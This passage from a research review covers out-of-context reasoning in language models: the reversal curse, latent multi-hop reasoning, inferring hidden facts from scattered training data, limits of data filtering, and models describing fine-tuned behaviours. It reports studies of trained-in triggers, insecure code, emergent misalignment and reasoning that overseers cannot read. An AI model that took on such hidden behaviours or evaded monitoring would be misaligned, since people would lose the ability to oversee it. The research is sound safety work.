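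Ma and colleagues tested the trick on a real model, a Llama with one billion weights. After fine-tuning on 100 couples, it answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with none without the added sentences. The result depended on the wording of those sentences and the length of the names. "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut that led it to name Bob as his own wife.

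Still, the experiment shows that plain next-token training can produce a reversal that no training sentence states. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also overcame the curse without specialised data, but did so by changing the model's design. The reversal curse therefore depends on what surrounds the fact in training and on how the model learns. If ordinary fine-tuning presents a new fact in only one order, the best forecast is still that the model will fail to reverse it, at least for the small models in the 2026 experiments. That forecast does not apply to every kind of backwards inference, since models have inverted functions they learned from examples.

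Some reversals would also be mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inversion of "A is B". A model trained on "Paris is a city" should not answer "Paris" whenever someone mentions a city. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description fits only one person.

### Two facts from separate documents

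In the two-document chatbot test, where the best average was 9%, the model had to combine two facts and also act on the result. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested only the combining. It used 693 invented chains, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. The model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, the model saw only the separate facts.

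Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They could usually answer the combined questions about the 243 chains if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the right city was nearly the same as on a city from a different question, so these models showed no sign of favouring the right answer. The 450 worked examples did not help, although examples of this kind had helped GPT-3 to act on descriptions of chatbots.

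The order in which a model looks up facts doesn't seem to be enough to explain the failure. A forward pass goes through the layers once, so the model must find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the chains would be in a usable order, and accuracy was far below half. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the order by training the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones, and separately tried rewarding the model for representing "Hay" internally partway through the question. Neither worked. They guess that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an answer, in a form it can't use to look up something else.

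Two changes to the facts did make a difference.

When both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions that combine them without writing out intermediate steps. The model may not be combining the facts, though. If "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same text, associating the two directly lowers the loss, so the model can learn the answer without using Hay.

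The researchers taught Llama 3 8B only one of the two facts needed to answer a question, for instance that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model could know the other fact, who created Scala, from pretraining. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It immediately answered about 20% of the questions that needed both facts, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it seems to have known both. It could not have memorised the answers, because no document links Nadia to Scala's creator.

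The second result clearly contradicts the strong form of the first prediction, though the accuracy is low. Balesni and colleagues found it surprising and could not explain it. If facts learned in fine-tuning had an internal form that kept the model from combining them with other facts, one such fact should have been enough to make the two-step inference fail.

The paper's history shows how easily a limit can be stated too generally. In its first version, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni and colleagues reported that models "completely fail" when the two facts appear in separate documents. The current version keeps that finding but warns that an artificial set-up can make models look less able than they are. It also warns that a model that succeeds with real facts may have memorised the answer or seen the facts together.

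*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* deals with that second danger by leaving out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models could still combine facts 80% of the time when the middle item was a country, but 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize. A single score for "two-hop reasoning" therefore depends heavily on which questions the test includes.

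### Two and three hops in newer models

The clearest change over time is in questions about facts that models already know from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a set of questions from loosely related facts, so that nobody is likely to have written down the answers. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state that joined the union at a position equal to Pushkin's age at death. Always guessing the commonest answer would score below 5%. The model had to give the answer immediately, and these are the results with the most favourable prompts:

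| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so lack of knowledge was not the obstacle for that model. It also did worse than the older Opus 4 on the combined questions.

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro included filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but the model does some computation at every token it reads, so the filler lets it do more computation before answering. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The Gemini scores are also uncertain because Google offers no way to turn off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer on the model's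 behalf and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

These results also settle a forecast Leo Gao made in January 2023, that future models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this into questions on the prediction site Manifold, with a deadline of 2026. The easier one was whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was whether it could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 was never right.

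Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong. That seems fair, though the harder question could be judged either way, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on a larger set of similar questions and Gao's original terms probably did not allow the worked examples in Greenblatt's prompts. In the 2026 primer, Evans, a co-author of the two-hop paper, called Greenblatt's posts "a notable update on past work".

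OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026. Rohan Subramani made up most of a set of 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Four of the questions asked for the element whose atomic number matches the number of letters in an inventor's surname, the inventor being the one who gave a city's airport its name. They differed in how they identified the city, with each version adding a step to the one before:

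| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimated Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops and Sol's at two to three. The test was informal, and a model can sometimes reach an answer without taking every step, but a difference this large is hard to explain by chance.

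The cause may be Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers more than once. That would give the model another chance to fetch a fact stored in a layer it has already passed. Balesni and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by training facts into chosen layers. Greater depth alone is a less likely explanation because, according to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Astra's hidden chain of computation is not substantially longer than GPT-4's (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until models reasoned in ways no person could read. Evans's slogan from 2023, no new knowledge without explicit verbal reasoning, is already false for short chains of familiar facts.

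### Limits that remain

Many current models still usually fail on long chains of facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) turned off written reasoning and asked three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, about chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. They counted only chains in which the model could recall each individual fact. The models combined two facts 37–64% of the time, but never exceeded 12% on chains of four or more.

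With the facts in the prompt, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions, even though invented names replaced the real ones and the prompt also contained 16 irrelevant chains. So memory accounts for much of the difficulty, but not all of it. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 29% at six, even with all the necessary facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models random networks of 50–60 points in the prompt. The three large models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

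None of these newer measurements repeats the experiment in which models failed completely. Greenblatt, Subramani, and Detkov and colleagues all used facts that models had learned in pretraining, probably from many documents. Balesni and colleagues found chance-level performance when both facts were new and came from separate fine-tuning documents. That 2024 result is the only evidence on whether a current model will combine two such facts, and it may be out of date given how fast the other scores have risen.

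Results are more encouraging for relations such as "equals" and "is less than", which come close to the test Evans proposed with "A implies B" and "B implies C". In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) introduced new symbols to a model and trained only the parameters that represent those symbols. For example, after training on a < b and b < c, they asked the model about a < c with neither premise in the prompt. They also tested symmetry, where a = b should imply b = a.

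The models mostly did better than chance by a statistically significant margin. The researchers could extract the right answer by phrasing the question in several ways, but the models were not consistent from one query to the next. The success with symmetry doesn't contradict the reversal curse, because judging whether b = a holds is easier than producing a missing name when both symbols can be in the question.

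Shaki and colleagues also found that the trained symbols formed an orderly structure, and concluded that the core of the reasoning happens during training. For "less than", training might place a below b on some internal scale, and b below c. This would already put a below c, so the model would not need a second step when asked how a and c compare.

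## An unknown city, biased coins and unnamed functions

In the two-hop experiments, the training documents stated the premises and the model had to combine them. In June 2024, Treutlein and colleagues ran experiments in which the documents didn't state the premises either. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on individual observations, such as the distance between an unnamed city and Sydney or the result of one coin flip, and then asked which city it was or which way the coin was biased. They called this inductive out-of-context reasoning, or inferring an unstated fact from many training documents that each give only weak evidence for it. These experiments are the most direct test of the first prediction, and the researchers Evans polled had expected most of them to fail.

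### Five tasks with one design

Every task starts from a latent fact z, such as "City 50337 is Paris". One procedure, φ_T, generates the training documents from z, and a different one, φ_E, generates the test questions:

d_1, …, d_n ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

With one exception in the functions task, the models never trained on anything like a test question. At test time they saw none of the training documents and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a model could do well only if it had worked out z in training.

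| Task | Latent fact | One training document | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | The coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | KLS landed heads | Is KLS more or less likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of functions | The functions in use are x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs with their outputs, all from one of the two | Which of these five functions could be in use? |
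| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is the value of X2? |

A model might give the right answer for a dull reason. It may say "Paris" when someone asks about an unknown city simply because Paris is famous. The untrained model is a poor comparison, because it usually refuses to answer open questions about names it has never seen. Treutlein and colleagues therefore scored the same answers under shuffled names. They asked about the other hidden cities and counted how often the model said "Paris" for those too. If there are K hidden items and a_i is the right answer for name i, then

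score = (1/K) Σ_i P(a_i | name i)

baseline = (1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j P(a_i | name j)

For any one name, the probabilities of the K answers add up to at most 1, so the baseline cannot exceed 1/K, which is 20% for five cities and about 5% for 19 functions. A model that had learned which cities were hidden, but not which code belonged to which city, would do no better than this.

### A city known only by its distances

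The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each named only by a random five-digit code. Each document was a question about the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and another city, with its answer. Treutlein and colleagues compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away so that the model could not identify it from nearby cities. They worded each question in five ways and added some comparisons among the hidden cities, for a total of 5,045 documents per city. They added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance in case the model had memorised the true figures.

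One distance narrows down the city's location very little. All the points 11,800 km from Santiago lie on a circle around it, and the random error widens that circle into a band several hundred kilometres across. A second distance gives another band, which crosses the first in two places, and a third usually rules out one of them. A person with a globe could find the city this way in a few minutes, but they would need to see the distances together, and no training document listed them together.

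After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a local food from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%. This question requires a second step, from the city to its cuisine, which combines a fact learned in fine-tuning with one from pretraining. Llama 3 8B later combined facts in the same way in the Scala experiment.

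The task was easier than it sounds, partly because the instructions at the top of every prompt explained that a GPS company had given codes to cities around the world and that the assistant knew their real names. The model therefore did not have to discover that City 50337 stood for a real city.

The hidden cities were also famous. When Treutlein and colleagues tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the clues included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The team therefore chose large, well-known cities, so the 56% applies to places that a model already tends to name.

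The models were less accurate about distances than about countries and food. Their error averaged 283 km for new cities more than 2,000 km away and was larger for closer cities, probably because the training data included no distances that short. A model could apparently identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge its distance from Brussels.

### Functions learned one value at a time

For the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names. A typical document was a few lines of Python code that applied one function to one whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the output. One such result isn't enough to identify the function. If f(19) = 6, for example, f might divide by 3 and round down, subtract 13 or do something else.

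GPT-3.5 could correctly define most of the simple functions at least some of the time, but it did poorly on ones that both multiply and add. It defined x − 1 correctly in about 65% of attempts and x + 5 in practically none, a difference that Treutlein and colleagues could not explain and thought might be partly noise. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it seemed to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to specify which. Some of the random names also caused errors. When a name began with "py", for example, the model sometimes gave the kind of label Python prints for a function instead of a definition.

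GPT-3.5 could still define functions such as x + 883 when the researchers repeated the experiment with constants of up to about 1,000, which are much rarer in ordinary text. They did this to check whether the model had succeeded only because it had seen all the earlier functions many times in pretraining.

The model could also invert functions, for instance by naming an input that gives −76, although the input always came first in training. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggested that a model that has identified a simple function can use what it already knows about inverting functions. It would have no comparable knowledge to help it get from a made-up film to its made-up director.

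Combining two functions was much harder, even though this was the only test task the researchers trained the model on. They trained it to chain eight of the functions, applying one to the output of another, and to add and subtract their outputs. They then tested it on functions it had only seen alone. It beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points on chaining and by 20 points on adding or subtracting. The weak result on chaining resembles the later failure to combine two new facts from separate documents.

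A co-author later checked whether the models' definitions match their predictions. The correlation between defining a function correctly and predicting its outputs beyond the training range was only about 0.16 across models and functions. One model accurately predicted the outputs of 1.75x within the training range, but on different attempts it defined the function as 1.5x, 2x or 3.5x. These results give some support to the sceptic's fallback position that predicting a pattern and describing it are different tasks, although the models had trained only on prediction and could often describe the pattern too.

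In the locations and functions tasks, each hidden fact had a name that the model could attach its conclusion to, but in the mixture task there were no names. Each run used two of five possible functions, and each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two, chosen at random. Nothing in the text indicated that there were two functions. After training, the model had to pick exactly the right two from a list of all five. Someone who knew only that there were two would guess correctly one time in ten. GPT-3.5 scored poorly but beat the shuffled baseline, and it gave the correct number of functions more often than the untrained model. It had learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in describing what it had learned.

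In the parity task, eight variables each equal 0 or 1, and each document states only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. If A + B + C + D is odd in one document and A + B + C + D + E is even in another, then E must be 1, but neither document is enough to show this alone. Computer scientists use parity as a standard example of a hard learning problem. GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3 models also beat the baseline, and the 8-billion-weight model stated the values better than the 70-billion-weight model.

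### How many coin flips it takes

We can calculate how little each document contributes in the coin task. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 70% or an 80% chance of landing heads. After one flip, the best strategy is to guess 80% if the coin landed heads and 70% if it landed tails. That guess is right 55% of the time, because ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55.

After n flips, the share of heads will be close to the coin's true rate p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.458/√n for the 70% coin and 0.4/√n for the 80% coin. For a guess that is right 90% of the time with either coin, the dividing line has to lie 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and the same number below 0.8:

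0.7 + 1.28 × 0.458/√n = 0.8 − 1.28 × 0.4/√n

n = (1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

Treutlein and colleagues calculated the figure exactly and got 122 flips, or 200 for 95% accuracy.

The training data contained far more flips than that, with 1,500 for each coin. Each document recorded one flip of one coin, and the model went through all the documents four times. Each run had four coins with arbitrary names. Two were fair, one was biased towards heads, and one was equally biased towards tails. The bias was 70% in half of the runs and 80% in the other half.

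The researchers then asked each model whether 100 flips of a coin had more likely produced 70 heads or 80. Every model preferred 80, so the preferred answer didn't reveal which coins a model had trained on, but the models trained on the 80% coins gave 80 a higher probability. From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Even if they chose the dividing line after seeing the answers, a random ordering would separate four GPT-4 models from the other four this cleanly only once in 70 tries, and 22 out of 24 would be rarer still. So the models had combined evidence from many documents.

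One reason may be that the models learned the wrong rates. On the training task itself, they treated a 70% coin as if it landed heads about 82% of the time, and an 80% coin as if it landed heads about 97% of the time. In that case, a model that answers "80" about a 70% coin is reporting the rate it learned fairly accurately. Treutlein and colleagues also scored the models against these learned rates. On questions where the models had to write out a probability, this raised GPT-4's scores and lowered GPT-3.5's.

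The training loss does not explain the exaggeration, because the loss is lowest at the true rate. For an 80% coin, the average loss per flip is about 0.50 if the model predicts 80%, 0.69 if it treats the coin as fair, and 0.73 if it predicts 97%. The models would therefore have had a lower loss if they had ignored the bias. Treutlein and colleagues mentioned two possible causes. Earlier training on human feedback tends to make a model's probabilities too extreme, and OpenAI may do something undisclosed in its fine-tuning service. A prediction based only on the loss would have been wrong about the probabilities the models learned, whether or not the models could describe them.

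The models did better on questions that didn't require the exact rate. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline when asked which way a coin leaned or how much to bet on heads, but it could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on all of these questions, though it was no better than GPT-3.5 at telling 70% from 80%.

### The same evidence in the prompt

For comparison, Treutlein and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, putting up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt before the test question. It again had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its average score was lower than the fine-tuned models' on every task. It did essentially no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity, and somewhat better than the baseline on the two function tasks.

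This is the opposite of the pattern with the invented chatbots, which models imitated better when the description was in the prompt. It is also odd because the prompt held enough evidence for at least some of the tasks. By the calculation above, 200 flips are enough to tell the two coins apart with 95% accuracy. Yet results improved little or not at all between 10 documents and 200.

The comparison favoured the fine-tuned models. They had seen up to 32,000 relevant documents, and the researchers had picked tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, without trying to find better prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the evidence in the prompt, though GPT-4o still did worse than fine-tuning on the city task. GPT-3.5's failure is useful mainly as evidence about when the inference happens. A fine-tuned model might in principle recall many memorised documents when asked a question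 and work out the answer then. That seems unlikely if GPT-3.5 can't work out the answer from 200 documents in its prompt. The models probably combined the evidence during training, although how they did so is in dispute.

Later models were better at using flips in the prompt. According to *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), the study *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that, given enough flips, models revise their estimate of a coin's bias roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Flipping Against All Odds* also describes the reverse of the sceptic's worry, in that a model can often state the right probabilities for a coin or a die but produce heavily skewed results when asked to flip or roll it.

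### What success depends on

Treutlein and colleagues also ran every task except functions on GPT-4, using settings they had chosen for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored higher on all four. On the cities task, it had also learned the training task better, with an error of about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 predicted new examples of the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered questions about the hidden facts more accurately, so better learning of the data cannot fully explain its higher scores.

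A comparison of two models that may differ in many undisclosed ways is weak evidence of a trend. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans thought the comparison probably understated GPT-4's advantage because of the borrowed settings. He also found neither model very impressive and guessed that future models might not be much better at these tasks.

The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the model. In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks on a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. When they fine-tuned all its layers, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. When they fine-tuned a single well-chosen layer, it did well on functions and had some success with cities. Fine-tuning all the layers would, on its own, have seemed to confirm the first prediction. They suspected that this method let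 the model fit the training examples too closely.

Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about their results. Performance varied considerably between runs and with the wording of the prompt, particularly on the mixture task. The hidden facts were simple, and the researchers had built each dataset to imply them. In ordinary pretraining text, the relevant documents would be scattered among vast numbers of irrelevant ones, which could make the inference harder, though the greater variety might also help. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because the reasoning would have to be far more complex. In the more than two years since then, models have become much better at chaining familiar facts without written steps, but tests of that skill do not measure how well they would infer a fact from thousands of weak clues.

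### Deleting facts from the training data

If models can fill gaps in this way, deleting dangerous facts from their training data may not be enough. In the interview, Evans compared the simplest kind of deletion to redacting classified documents by crossing out the secret wherever it appears and leaving the text around it. Someone with thousands of such pages might be able to work out what is missing. Evans was less worried about a model that could guess the secret on request than about one that finished training already knowing it and able to use it in plans. He added that models were not close to doing this, and that deleting whole documents might make it a lot harder.

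Developers filter their data. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of harmful content before pretraining, with more specific filters to come later.

The best evidence on whether this works comes from models pretrained from scratch on filtered text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about a sensitive area of biology and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. On questions about the removed subject, these models did far worse than a model trained on the unfiltered text, and scored at chance level in one form of the test. They did about as well on everything else. Extensive further training on the subject did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. The models do not seem to have reconstructed much of the subject from whatever clues remained in the data.

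Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran an experiment closer to Evans's redacted pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out single words and phrases, since models can learn from very small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a marker for hidden text and left the rest of the document in place. The resulting models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so models of this size could not infer the hidden content from the text that remained. The models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

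In another version, the models could read the medical tokens but were never trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford worried that a model might still learn something about medicine this way, and cited Treutlein and colleagues as one reason. The models probably did learn something, since restoring their performance on medical text took only about a quarter as much retraining as it did for models that had never seen the tokens.

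Within the range that Rathi and Radford tested, filtering became more effective as models grew, although larger models might be expected to fill gaps better. Their largest model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Because this figure compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, it can rise even while the filtered models improve, as long as they improve more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warned that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few passages that a filter misses.

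None of this contradicts the result with City 50337, where the training data contained thousands of documents whose only purpose was to identify the city. Filters usually remove much of the indirect evidence along with the facts. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and their stricter filter dropped between 8% and 9% of pretraining documents. Some facts may also be impossible to infer from other text, because people discovered them by experiment and wrote nothing else that implies them. The filtered models were small by current standards, so these studies don't rule out that a much larger model would infer more.

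Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and a model can then learn the information directly instead of inferring it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could still complete some passages word for word after an exact-match filter had removed them from the training data. Some of the examples barely test memory, such as a web page whose second line repeats its first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling as the main difficulty with filtering, because a person or program has to decide which passages to remove from an enormous collection.

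*DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, casts doubt on how long the ignorance lasts. It found that filtered models with about a billion weights caught up with unfiltered ones on medical text after very little retraining. The study measured something different from O'Brien and colleagues, so it may not contradict the durability they reported. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which would not help it much with factual questions. *DETER* does not extend its findings to dangerous knowledge or larger models.

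O'Brien and colleagues also suggested that filtering works better for some targets than others. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Filtering has been much less successful against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. This fits the idea that a model can learn from scattered evidence, since nearly everything people write contains evidence of how they behave.

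Even a perfect filter would not stop a model from using the missing information when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a relevant passage. A model that can search the web could find such passages, and one that can reason at length might work out some of the missing facts. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, though such a system could reason explicitly. Rathi and Radford see an advantage for filtering here, because a model that has to rebuild deleted knowledge in its chain of thought is easier to monitor. That advantage disappears if the model has already made the inference during training, as GPT-3.5 did with the cities.

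## Models that describe behaviours they were fine-tuned into

In the experiments with cities, coins and functions, the hidden fact was about the world. To test the second prediction, researchers use the same design with a hidden fact about the model itself. They fine-tune a model on examples of some behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, and leave out any words that describe the behaviour. Then they ask the model about itself in a new conversation, so it can't infer the answer by looking back at its choices.

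If the second prediction is right, a model that gambles at every opportunity should still call itself a careful assistant. Since January 2025, researchers have found that some fine-tuned models describe their new behaviour correctly, some rarely mention it and some claim the opposite. Researchers also disagree about whether a correct description shows that a model knows anything about itself.

### The first report

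Betley and colleagues published the first report, *Tell me about yourself*, in January 2025. In one experiment they trained models to choose a risky option over a safe one in a wide range of decisions. Evans, a co-author, writes that the model afterwards described itself as "risk-loving", although the training data never mentioned risk. Models trained to write insecure code could also describe this behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, give "The code I write is insecure" as an example.

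The training loss did not score these descriptions, so the strong form of the second prediction is false. It is less clear what the descriptions show. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) noted in *Self-Interpretability* that the models might have some access to their own tendencies, or the training that made them choose risky options might also have made them call themselves risk-seeking.

Not all of the first results have been easy to reproduce. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that the models could report having such a trigger. When Wang and colleagues repeated this with Gemma 3, the model learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly, but it became less accurate than before fine-tuning at answering questions about whether it had a trigger.

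### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces these descriptions. They took three tasks from the first report and used a different open model for each:

- Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, learned to make risky economic choices.
- Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 32 billion weights, learned to write insecure code.
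- A larger Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, learned to play Make Me Say. In this game the model has to get another player to say a secret word without using the word itself, and without the player working out what it is. The secret words were "ring" and "spring".

The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Most called for a one-word answer or a number from 0 to 100. For the game, they asked the model which word it wanted the user to say, for instance by having it pick from a list of ten or give a dictionary definition. The score was the share of responses they classified as self-aware.

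Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights, developers can freeze them and train a small addition called an adapter. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights. The smallest adapter of this type has rank 1, and adds to the result

α b (a · x)

where a and b are lists of numbers learned in training and α is a fixed scale. For a table with 4,000 rows and 14,000 columns, this means training 18,000 numbers instead of 56 million. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only push the layer's output along one direction, b. The input determines how strong the push is and whether it goes forwards or backwards.

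If the adapter always pushes in one direction, adding a fixed vector might have the same effect. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained such vectors in two ways. They extracted the main direction from what the adapter added at the last 20 positions of a text, and they separately trained a vector from scratch to make the completions in the training data more likely. They then added each vector to the original model's internal activity.

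| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

One vector was therefore enough to produce most of the effect. The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, because Bozoukov and colleagues chose the best layer for each task and give no sample sizes. They also don't report how the models answered before fine-tuning.

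Another of their tests partly makes up for the missing baseline. They trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risky choices and on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. The vectors pointed in largely unrelated directions, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. When the researchers added a risk vector and asked about code, the model gave a self-aware answer only 18–22% of the time. With a code vector and questions about risk, it did so 10–11% of the time. If an irrelevant vector leaves the model's usual answers mostly unchanged, then its usual answers were very different from those it gave after the matching training.

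Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each vector whatever it shared with vectors from the other task. The scores stayed at 92–100% for risk and 82–87% for code. So fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models described one kind of behaviour, without giving them a general ability to report on themselves. The researchers suggest that the models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each context.

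### Self-ratings before and after retraining

If a model's description of itself depends on its behaviour, reversing the behaviour should reverse the description. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in general.

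They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then retrained each model on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. Including the three originals, this gave them 15 models to compare.

To measure behaviour, they put 320 provocative prompts to each model ten times and kept the most harmful of the ten replies, as judged by the original GPT-4.1. To measure self-description, they asked in four ways whether the model was harmless or harmful. It had to choose a word, give a number, rate how well a statement described it, or follow a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French" and harmful ones in German. Each method produced 500 responses per model, and the researchers varied the order of the two options. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and each cell below gives the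 score before fine-tuning, after the harmful training and after the retraining:

| Model and training data | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
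| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

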